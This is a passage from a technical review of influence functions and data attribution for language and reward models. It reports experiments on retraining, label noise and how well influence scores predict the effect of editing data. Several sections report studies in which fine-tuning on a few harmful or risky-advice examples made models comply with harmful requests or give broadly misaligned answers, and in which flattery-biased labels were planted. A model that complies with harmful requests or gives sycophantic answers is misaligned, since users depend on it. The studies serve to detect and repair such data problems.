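MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It fixes the initialisation and the data order so that the same data always produce the same model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of a ResNet-9's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. The comparison favours MAGIC because the test used one particular training run, while the other methods estimate an average over runs. But MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly,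 while the estimates from EK-FAC and from TRAK, a method that compresses gradients, had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC was less accurate for removals as large as 20% of the data.

For each quantity of interest, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single prediction on the ResNet, it was still 20 to 100 times faster than EK-FAC or TRAK, but those methods need barely any more compute as the number of predictions grows. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, so standard training programs often need adjusting first.

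*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, that reduce the computation needed to estimate how training examples influence many predictions. One backward pass can give the influence of every example on any one weighted sum of predictions, so the algorithms choose a few informative sums and estimate the individual influences from them. Each sum also requires one extra forward calculation. Each algorithm beat the practical alternatives at its own task, on a ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million parameters. A company interested in 200 score gaps could therefore run fewer than 200 passes, though it would lose some accuracy.

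### Predicting a distribution of models

MAGIC removes randomness by fixing the seed, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues try to predict how the whole distribution of trained models would change. The company could train ten reward models with different seeds, add the estimated shift from deleting the fifty labels to each, and count how often response B outscores response A before and after. This estimates how likely a ranking is to reverse, which a single shifted model cannot do.

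In one test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose handwritten digits whose removal from the training data should make a network's output vary less between training runs. When they retrained without those digits, the output did vary less.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a distribution to avoid the Hessian altogether. They sample parameters around the trained model with probability density proportional to

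exp(−Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²).

Parameters with a low total loss are therefore more likely, and the last term keeps the samples close to θₛ. Increasing the weight on one example's loss ℓ in the sum changes the average of a quantity f at the rate −Cov(ℓ, f), the negative of their covariance. To first order, removing the example changes the average by +Cov(ℓ, f).

The spread of the samples still depends on the inverse curvature. Suppose there is one parameter, the average loss has curvature a, and the penalty is negligible. The variance of the samples is then 1/(na). If the example's loss has slope g and f has slope v, their covariance is gv/(na), which is exactly the influence estimate for removing the example. When the loss is not quadratic, the covariance also includes effects that the Hessian does not capture.

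The method takes noisy gradient steps around θₛ and records the losses at each step. It works for any differentiable network. In retraining tests on a ResNet-9, it was about as accurate as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models that Kreer and colleagues timed, but they did not retrain models of that size to check the accuracy. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, EK-FAC was more accurate, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The speed is promising, but there is little evidence yet that the estimates are good enough for reward models.

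### Is leave-one-out retraining the right target?

These papers disagree about whether a mismatch with retraining counts against an influence estimate. Bae, Ng and colleagues propose the PBRF as the standard for judging estimates, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopts it for large language models. Schioppa and colleagues would test estimates after a limited number of fine-tuning steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend retraining as "not broken, just noisy" and would compare distributions of retrained models.

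Noise makes the effect of removing a single example hard to measure. Suppose a score gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one label changes its average by 0.01. To make that change twice its standard error, the company would need 800 models trained with the label and 800 without. If removing fifty labels changes the average by 0.1, eight of each are enough. When Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE, its measured accuracy also dropped sharply when they removed only one example. A low correlation with leave-one-out retraining can therefore come from noise in the retraining results, even if the estimate is good.

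Some researchers reduce the noise by continuing training from the final parameters with the example removed. Koh and Liang used this kind of test, which helps explain why their correlation of 0.86 for a small network is so much higher than the results for networks above. But if the model had not converged, the test can measure the effect of the extra training as well as that of the removal.

The influence estimate can be wrong about retraining even without noise, as in the two-parameter warm-start example, which has no randomness. Evaluating an estimate only against the PBRF would never reveal this error. For a company that intends to delete labels and retrain, the most relevant test is to remove groups of labels, retrain with several seeds, and average the results. The PBRF is still a useful check on the calculation, because it shows whether a poor prediction comes from the arithmetic or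 from the assumptions.

### A small adapter with weight decay

Fine-tuning meets some of the classical conditions better than training from scratch. Suppose the company trains a small adapter to produce the scores, with weight decay as the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². A common type of adapter multiplies two trained matrices, so the objective is not convex.

The simplest version has two numbers, a and b, whose product is the score gap between two responses. With the earlier record of eight wins and two losses and λ = 0.01, the objective is

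−0.8 log σ(ab) − 0.2 log σ(−ab) + 0.005(a² + b²).

With weight decay, the model whose score gap is ab has one minimum at a = b = 1.15 and another at a = b = −1.15. Both give a score gap of 1.32. The Hessian is invertible at each, so the local theorem applies. For flipping a win, the formula gives a change in the gap of −0.60 at either minimum, and the actual change is −0.52. The estimate is the same at both minima because they represent the same reward model. Without weight decay, every pair with ab = 1.386 would be a minimum and the Hessian would be singular.

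Weight decay leaves some flat directions in a larger adapter. Applying a matching rotation to the columns of one matrix and the rows of the other changes neither their product nor the penalty. The rotation also leaves every score unchanged, so these flat directions do not affect the estimate. However, weight decay does not rule out other minima, which may give different scores.

Convergence is a harder condition to meet. With 15,000 comparisons in batches of 16, one pass over the data takes about K = 940 steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.0001, plain gradient descent would have an effective damping of 1/(ηK), or about 11. A weight decay of λ = 0.01 is negligible beside that, so the length of training limits how much the parameters move far more than weight decay does.

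Most developers use the optimiser AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and applies weight decay outside the loss, so these figures would change. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that many trajectory methods wrongly assume plain gradient descent. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, with AdamW and predicted the effect of removing an example from a single training step. At their lowest learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the predictions and the results of actual retraining from 0.33 to 0.67. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlation was only 0.28 even with this correction. In tests on smaller networks, predictions were also better for examples near the end of training, because errors had fewer steps to build up.

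An adapter starts from pretrained weights and often trains only briefly, so it is well suited to trajectory methods. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an adapter for the language model Gemma-2B by removing random 1% subsets of its instruction data. The rank correlation was 0.97. EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing in the same test, so using an adapter does not by itself make estimates from the final weights reliable.

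## Do the predictions hold when language models are retrained?

Ilyas and Engstrom tested whether influence estimates could predict changes in loss after retraining. Most studies of language models use easier tests. Some researchers check whether the examples with the highest influence are relevant to a behaviour. Others remove those examples, retrain, and check whether the behaviour changes more than it does after removing random ones. An estimate can pass both tests without predicting the size of any change.

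Retraining also limits the size of the models researchers can test. By 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* had scaled influence functions from models of 300 million parameters to 52 billion. The retraining studies below fine-tune models of at most about 7 billion parameters, and the models they train from scratch are far smaller.

### Finding the text that taught a rule

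To judge whether influence scores find the right examples, one has to know which examples taught the behaviour. *Under the Influence* settles this by retraining. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of text and chose four grammatical rules, such as the one that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". They used a parser to find the training sentences that show a rule, and trained a second model without them. They then kept only the test pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences should have a high influence on those pairs. (The researchers used a single random seed, so chance probably accounts for some of the pairs.)

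For each pair of correct and incorrect sentences, the researchers ranked about five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. With the best of three influence estimates, 86% of the top ten sentences showed the rule about "there are". The figure was at most 51% for the word order of questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative context, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". In a similar test on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, sentences that mention both names made up at most 35% of the top ten in the main corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

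K-FAC did best on all four rules and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was the weakest throughout. The researchers also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. It found reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence estimate on questions, and did worse on everything else. Its poor result on facts comes partly from subtracting one sentence's keyword score from the other's. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the subtraction leaves a search for "France". Without it, BM25 did much better on facts.

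Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it shows a pronoun agreeing with "boy". When the researchers used K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the sentences, some of them already counted in those groups, were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute the fragments to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

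An earlier study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), reached a much more negative conclusion. Li and colleagues fine-tuned adapters for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on a mixture of harmless examples and 20 harmful ones. Llama then complied with about 90% of harmful test requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone. Li and colleagues looked up the top-ranked training example for each harmful response. The table shows, for Llama, how often that example was one of the harmful ones.

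| Harmful share of training data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

When 8% of the examples were harmful, the three gradient-based methods identified them no better than random selection would. Representation similarity, which compares the model's internal state at the end of two texts and uses no gradients, almost always ranked a harmful example first but was less reliable further down the list. Harmful examples made up 51% of its top twenty for Llama and only 16% for Mistral.

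### Removing influential sentences before pretraining

If sentences that merely resemble a grammatical rule help a model learn it, removing them should do damage. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this on 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, each from a different starting point. For each pair of test sentences, the quantity of interest was

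−log σ(s(grammatical) − s(ungrammatical)),

where s is the log-probability of the sentence. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-probabilities as scores.

For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that show it directly and used EK-FAC to find the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. For a rule about reflexives in sentences with a relative clause, one of the 60,000 was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves," which has a reflexive but no relative clause. They removed the 60,000 sentences and retrained each model from its original starting point, with the remaining data in the same order. As a baseline, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

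Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon in every model. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was mostly confined to the targeted phenomenon, where accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on the others. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs lowered accuracy less, so the scores reflected more than shared words.

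For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues could also remove 60,000 sentences that show the phenomenon directly, and this too did less harm. This comparison is harder to interpret because they chose the sentences at random and left the other direct examples in the corpus.

This is the clearest evidence that influence scores can identify text that matters to a language model. But as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the scores predict how much the text matters. They divided each score by a measure of the gradient's size, so the scores were not estimates of the change in loss. The largest drops also tended to come from phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one with 31% accuracy. Dai and colleagues warn that in those cases, removing the sentences may have changed the models' preferences about the templates behind the test sentences, rather than what they had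 learned about the grammar.

Removing whole documents has worked less well for toxicity. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text, and penalised about 2% of tokens during training. This reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The document scores had not separated toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text.

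### Deleting, doubling and rewriting fine-tuning examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, made several different edits to the same examples. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 instruction-response pairs. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The quantity f was the average log-probability of 300 abstaining responses. They used EK-FAC to select the 1,600 examples with the highest influence on f and the 1,600 with the lowest, each 2.5% of the data.

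The influence formula predicts that doubling the weight of the high-influence examples should make a model abstain more, and deleting them should make it abstain less. The low-influence examples have negative influence, so doubling or deleting them should have the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues retrained the models with the data in a fixed order and found that neither doubling nor deleting examples reliably had the predicted effect. The effects were weak, varied during training and were sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

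Then they kept the instructions and replaced the responses with stock refusals to answer. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

| Model | No edit | Random examples rewritten | High-influence examples rewritten | Low-influence examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
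| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with sentences that agree to help had the opposite effect, and again the effect was larger than with random examples. Abstention increased in OLMo2-7B after the low-influence examples' responses were changed, but the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. The next table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. Without any edit to the training data, it scored 0.841.

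| Edit to 1,600 examples | High influence | Low influence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as agreement | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Both results for doubling went against the predicted direction. Rewriting responses as agreement did great damage, most of all with high-influence examples but also a lot with random ones. On another benchmark, WildJailbreak, choosing examples by influence gave little or no advantage over choosing them at random. The score fell from 0.792 to 0.334 with high-influence examples, 0.346 with random ones and 0.471 with low-influence ones.

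### Why rewriting is a different edit

Let I(z) denote the influence of example z on f. To first order, deleting z changes f by −I(z)/n, and rewriting z as z′ changes f by [I(z′) − I(z)]/n.

Luo and colleagues ranked examples by I(z), which depends on the original response. The ranking therefore doesn't predict the effect of a new response, whose gradient may point in a very different direction. Matlin and colleagues note more generally that an estimate for one kind of data change does not justify a conclusion about another.

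The influence formula still applies to a rewrite if one also computes I(z′). Luo and colleagues did this for the abstaining responses, using the model trained on the original data. Influence rose in all the groups they examined, and most for the low-influence examples, whose influence changed sign. This agrees with the direction of the results, but they did not compare the predicted and actual sizes of the change. If the first-order formula held, the weak effect of deletion would mean that I(z) contributed little and that nearly all the effect of rewriting came from the new responses.

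Flipping a label is the simplest rewrite. If a reward model already predicts the label, flipping it moves the model much further than removing the example does. Something similar probably happens with text. A response to which the model already assigns high probability has a small gradient, so deleting it changes little, but replacing it with an unlikely stock refusal introduces a large gradient.

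Rewriting influential examples usually had a larger effect than rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues compared influence with other ways of choosing examples for OLMo2-1B, including gradient similarity, TRAK, the size of the loss, and a probe that detects unanswerable questions from the model's internal state. Influence and its absolute value were the two best rankings for increasing abstention. The absolute value ignores whether an example supports or opposes the behaviour, which suggests that the ranking mainly finds instructions where a different response would matter. One high-influence example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. One low-influence example was a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", which the response answered confidently. Both are natural places to teach a model when to abstain. Luo and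 colleagues did not include keyword search in the comparison, so it is unclear whether a simple search for such questions would have worked as well.

The ranking computed for the smallest model also worked on the other three. That could save a lot of computation, and it is further evidence that the ranking depends more on the examples' content than on the details of one model's parameters.

### Was the effect too small to see?

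Reweighting could have failed because random variation between training runs hid its effect. Consistent with this, deleting 1,600 random examples lowered the HarmBench score by 0.035, more than the 0.016 drop from deleting the high-influence ones. Dai and colleagues had a better chance of seeing an effect because they compared each retrained model with an original that had the same starting point and data order, and repeated the comparison five times.

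However, noise does not seem to be the whole explanation, because larger edits should have made the effect visible despite it. Luo and colleagues tried edits of 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples. The effect of rewriting generally grew with the number of examples, but the effects of deletion and doubling showed no consistent pattern, and in several cases a larger edit moved the behaviour further in the wrong direction.

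### Many examples can teach the same thing

Redundancy explains more of the failures. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained an adapter for OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples for each behaviour in several ways, including EK-FAC, a probe and a language model that read each example, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. Except for refusals, this rarely worked better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet the model still used such phrases after 10% of the data was removed.

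Rosser and Lee also trained the adapter on coding problems alone, and every behaviour except refusal still appeared, although some were weaker. They suspect that the model had learned these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that almost any examples of an assistant doing a task would bring them out. If thousands of examples contribute about equally, removing the top-ranked ones can't have much more effect than removing examples at random, even if every influence estimate is exact. The formula would correctly predict a small effect for each example.

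Refusal fits the same explanation. Training on coding problems alone did not teach the model to refuse, so fewer examples were responsible for refusals, and removing them had an effect. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data, refusals returned. Redundancy may also be why Luo and colleagues saw no clear effect from deletion, since they removed at most 5% of the data.

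The experiment on facts also points to redundancy. In *Under the Influence*, the model trained on the main corpus had learned about 113 of 601 facts that the text supported. The researchers then removed the sentences they could find that mention both names in a fact, along with many that mention only one. A model trained on the filtered text got 52 of the 113 facts wrong and the rest right. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses or come from sentences that the filter missed.

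Rewriting can fail for the same reason as deletion. Rosser and Lee removed bold formatting from their training data, but the model used bold as often as before. This was a single informal experiment, but it suggests that removing a habit from the data is different from supplying examples of the opposite behaviour, as Luo and colleagues did.

### Poor curvature estimates

Li and colleagues blame their results partly on the Hessian. An adapter's Hessian has curvature in relatively few directions, so they argue that its inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by γ once damping γ is added. In that case, an influence estimate only measures gradient similarity.

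The argument is incomplete because having few curved directions is not enough. The training examples' gradients lie in those directions, at least for the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the damping must outweigh the curvature there too.

LiSSA apparently made little use of curvature in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of gradient similarity's in 16 of the 18 comparisons they report. Their study is therefore strong evidence against gradient similarity and DataInf, but weak evidence about influence estimates that make real use of curvature. In *Under the Influence*, K-FAC beat gradient similarity on every rule and on facts. Luo and colleagues also found that EK-FAC chose better examples to rewrite than gradient similarity did. But the reweighting experiments that failed also used EK-FAC, so a better approximation of the curvature does not solve the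 problem by itself.

Li and colleagues also suggest that the models may not have converged, which would break the formula's assumptions in ways the previous section described. They found that accuracy was unstable during fine-tuning for influence estimates but steady for representation similarity. This finding again applies mainly to gradient similarity, because the curvature had so little effect on their influence estimates.

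### Measuring the wrong quantity

A more fundamental explanation, according to Li and colleagues, is that changes in a model's parameters need not match changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on either harmless or harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance (0.13), but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests.

This is a good reason not to judge an edit by how far the parameters move. The objection does not apply to influence on a behaviour. That calculation multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of f, so its result can differ in sign for two shifts of the same length, as their effects on f can.

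A more serious problem is that f may not isolate the behaviour. The log-probability of a sentence depends on its topic and vocabulary as well as its grammar. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", *Under the Influence* got good results only by subtracting the influence on the ungrammatical sentence from the influence on the grammatical one, which cancels most of what the two sentences share. The subtraction made little difference for the other two rules and for facts. The paper also cites Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that influence on a test loss tends to pick out examples related to generic features of the query, and that measuring a specific concept in the model works better.

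Luo and colleagues used the log-probability of abstaining responses alone, so some of the examples they selected may have affected the wording of those responses rather than the decision to abstain. No one has tested whether using a difference between two log-probabilities would have made the effects of deleting and doubling examples more predictable. With a reward model, the score gap between two responses to the same prompt is already a difference of this kind.

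### Relevant examples and predicted effects

Rosser and Lee ran a control experiment in which they knew which training examples caused the model's misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model without them and measured how often it gave misaligned answers.

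| Method for choosing 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Change in internal activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found 191 more of the bad examples than the activation method did, yet the model gave misaligned answers twice as often after removing EK-FAC's selections as after removing the activation method's. Some of that difference could be chance, since Rosser and Lee report one result for each method. But the comparison shows that counting the relevant examples a method finds can be misleading, because some affect the model more than others. The language model did so well because bad financial advice is recognisable without any knowledge of the trained model. It would not have this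 advantage with harmful examples that look harmless.

Methods also differ in which training examples they rank as important. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, internal states or shared words, ranked the training examples in a moderately similar order. Methods that used different kinds agreed much less. Representation similarity may be the better tool for finding harmful examples, but its scores do not estimate the effect of retraining.

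None of these retraining studies compared predicted and actual changes over many edits, which is necessary to test such estimates. Quirke and colleagues did so for GPT-2 and found that EK-FAC's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual changes. A company could reasonably use EK-FAC to decide which examples to inspect, but it would still have to retrain the model to find out what deleting them does.

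## Can influence scores find and repair bad preference labels?

Suppose the company suspects that some of its 100,000 labels are wrong but doesn't know which. It could rank every comparison by influence, inspect the worst, and delete or reverse the labels it disagrees with. To do this, it first needs some comparisons whose labels it trusts. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on noisy feedback, also requires a few clean labels, because you generally can't tell from noisy labels alone how often annotators make mistakes. If A beats B in eight of ten comparisons, you can't tell from those results whether the two losses were mistakes or honest disagreement.

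The trusted comparisons form a validation set, and the quantity of interest is the model's total loss on them. For a linear reward model, summing the earlier formula for a single test comparison gives a training comparison's influence on this loss:

−(1 − p) Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ) eⱼᵀH⁻¹d,

where p and d belong to the training comparison, and qⱼ and eⱼ to the j-th validation comparison. The main suspects are the labels with the highest influence, because they do most to raise this loss.

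### Finding planted errors

Min and colleagues tested this approach on reward models they trained on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They planted two kinds of error. To favour length, they took a random 20% of the comparisons and made every label favour the longer response, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. To favour flattery, they had two language models rate each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5. They then reversed the label wherever the preferred response was less sycophantic than the other by under 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels.

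Each validation set contained comparisons in which annotators had preferred the opposite behaviour. The length set had 2,629 in which they preferred the shorter response, and the flattery set had 171 in which they preferred the less sycophantic one.

The table gives each method's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspect than a randomly chosen untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

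| Ranking method | AUC, length | AUC, flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on validation loss | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Low predicted probability of the label | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Distance from the validation examples (Mahalanobis) | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Distance from the nearest validation examples | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The second method uses only the factor 1 − p from the influence formula. It does much worse than the full formula because HH-RLHF already contains many surprising labels, most of them unrelated to length or flattery. The rest of the formula picks out the surprising labels that push the model away from the preferences in the validation set.

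Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response was more helpful, and flagged the labels that disagreed with the models' answers. When influence scores wrongly flagged the same share of good labels as GPT-4o did, they caught 5.3% more of the length errors and 14.8% more of the flattery errors. Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so a company should repeat this comparison before relying on the result.

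Even with an AUC of 0.80, most flagged labels are not planted errors, because errors are rare. A threshold that catches 80% of the length errors also flags 34% of the untouched labels. The flagged set then contains about 790 planted errors and 4,700 other labels, so a reviewer would find one planted error in every seven flagged comparisons, compared with one in 15 when reading at random. For flattery, the rate improves only from one in 24 to one in 16.

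The study also lacks an obvious baseline, which is to flag every comparison where the annotator preferred the longer response. This rule would catch all the planted length errors by construction. In the validation data, 57% of labels favour the longer response. If the training data were similar, the rule would wrongly flag about 61% of the untouched labels, giving it an AUC of about 0.7. Influence scores do better than this, but the margin is much smaller than it appears from the table.

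These scores came from DataInf, which did no better than chance in an earlier experiment at finding harmful examples that made up 8% of the data. Two differences may explain why it worked here. First, Min and colleagues added up influence over many validation comparisons, which averages out some of the noise. Second, each comparison's gradient is a difference between two responses to the same prompt, which cancels much of what the responses share. Min and colleagues did not test plain gradient similarity, so we can't tell whether DataInf's curvature estimate helped.

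### Checking real labels

Unlike planted errors, real ones may not follow a simple rule, so Min and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels and selected the 100 labels with the highest influence for each bias. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged which response was more helpful and honest without seeing the original labels. They also judged 100 randomly chosen comparisons from each dataset.

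| Comparisons | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flattery, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Flattery, 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

One suspect label concerned someone locked out of their car. The annotator preferred a long reply about a jump-start app over a short one that suggested calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance.

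The ranking clearly directs reviewers to worse labels. But reversing all 100 length suspects without reading them would correct 47 labels and spoil 38, so nearly all the benefit depends on human review. "Wrong" here means only that later judges disagreed with the first annotator, which is a looser standard than in the planted experiment. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree most about complex or ambiguous prompts, where there may be no right label to restore.

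### Reversing or deleting the suspects

Min and colleagues tried reversing labels without review. They returned to the data with planted length errors, reversed the labels with the highest influence, and retrained. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, weighted by the sizes of their validation sets, which together make up the whole validation split.

| Labels reversed | Accuracy where the shorter response won | Accuracy where the longer response won | Overall accuracy |
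|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original data, no planted errors | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy rose by up to 14.2 percentage points where the shorter response was preferred and fell by up to 6.9 points where the longer one was. In the flattery experiment, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic set and fell from 74% to 68% on the more sycophantic set.

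These results confirm that reversing high-influence labels moves a model in the predicted direction. They are weaker evidence that the model improved, because Min and colleagues measured the gains on the same comparisons they had used to choose which labels to reverse. In the length experiment, every reward model also scored just below 50% on the full validation split, slightly worse than guessing. Another reward model, trained on a different part of Anthropic's dataset, reached 69% on held-out comparisons.

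Reversing 9.84% of the labels gave higher accuracy on the shorter-response set than the original data did. Min and colleagues suggest that the extra reversals removed length bias already in HH-RLHF. Overcorrection is just as plausible, because accuracy on the other set fell below its level with the original data.

The ranking could also be adjusted for reversing labels instead of deleting them. Each score estimates the effect of deleting a label, and reversing the label has 1/(1 − p) times that effect, where p is the probability the model gives to the label as recorded. Dividing each score by 1 − p would therefore give a higher rank to wrong labels that the model has already learned.

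Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, deleted suspect comparisons instead. They trained an adapter for Llama-3.2-1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, without the source texts. They used the conjugate gradient method to compute each training comparison's influence on 100 validation comparisons, then removed the most harmful ones and retrained. Their best result came from removing 10%, which raised test accuracy by 1.5%. They report that this gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of an accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points. Removing 15% left accuracy almost unchanged.

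Deleting scattered label errors may never improve a reward model much. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with randomly swapped labels. One model's average score margin halved only when 16% of the labels were swapped, and a larger model's halved only at 33%.

Gradient similarity, which leaves out curvature, was about as good as random selection at finding harmful comparisons but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing influence's top 30% reduced it to about 56%. The two methods' choices of helpful comparisons overlapped about as much as two random lists would. This counts against Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's speculation that helpful comparisons lie in flat regions where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix, because curvature would then matter little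 and the two methods should choose nearly the same comparisons. Another possible cause of the difference in accuracy is noise, since each Hessian product came from a batch of only 20 examples.

### Correcting the annotator

Influence scores can also show how an annotator's standards differ from an expert's. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The simulated expert, Alice, prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of these ratings. She gives correctness the most weight and verbosity a negative weight. Bob, the non-expert, uses different weights, including a positive one for verbosity, and agrees with Alice on about 73% of comparisons.

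Bob labels 8,218 training comparisons and Alice labels 432 for validation. The correction then takes four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Compute the influence of each of Bob's labels on the loss on Alice's.
3. Divide Bob's labels at the median into a more helpful half and a more harmful half.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the halves using the differences in the four ratings, and give its weights to Bob.

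Across five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8%, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on his new labels rose by an average of 2.2%. Two methods based on distance from the validation examples made Bob worse. The procedure still worked when Alice labelled only 50 comparisons.

This use of influence tolerates a lot of error in individual scores, because it estimates only four weights from thousands of comparisons. The simulation also makes the task easier than it would be with people. Alice and Bob see identical ratings and differ only in how they weigh them, whereas a real non-expert may fail to notice that an answer is incorrect. The simulation revises an annotator's judgement by fitting a classifier to 8,218 scores, which a real annotator would not do.

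### Why the highest scores made poor training data

If low-scoring comparisons do harm, it seems natural to train only on the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues found that this works badly for DPO. They score a comparison by minus its influence on the average validation loss, so a high score means helpful. With m validation comparisons, the score is

β²(1 − p) · (1/m) Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ) eⱼᵀd.

For a comparison in which A beat B, d is now the gradient of log π(A|x) minus the gradient of log π(B|x), and eⱼ is the same difference for a validation comparison. Zhang and colleagues leave out H⁻¹, so their score is a form of gradient similarity.

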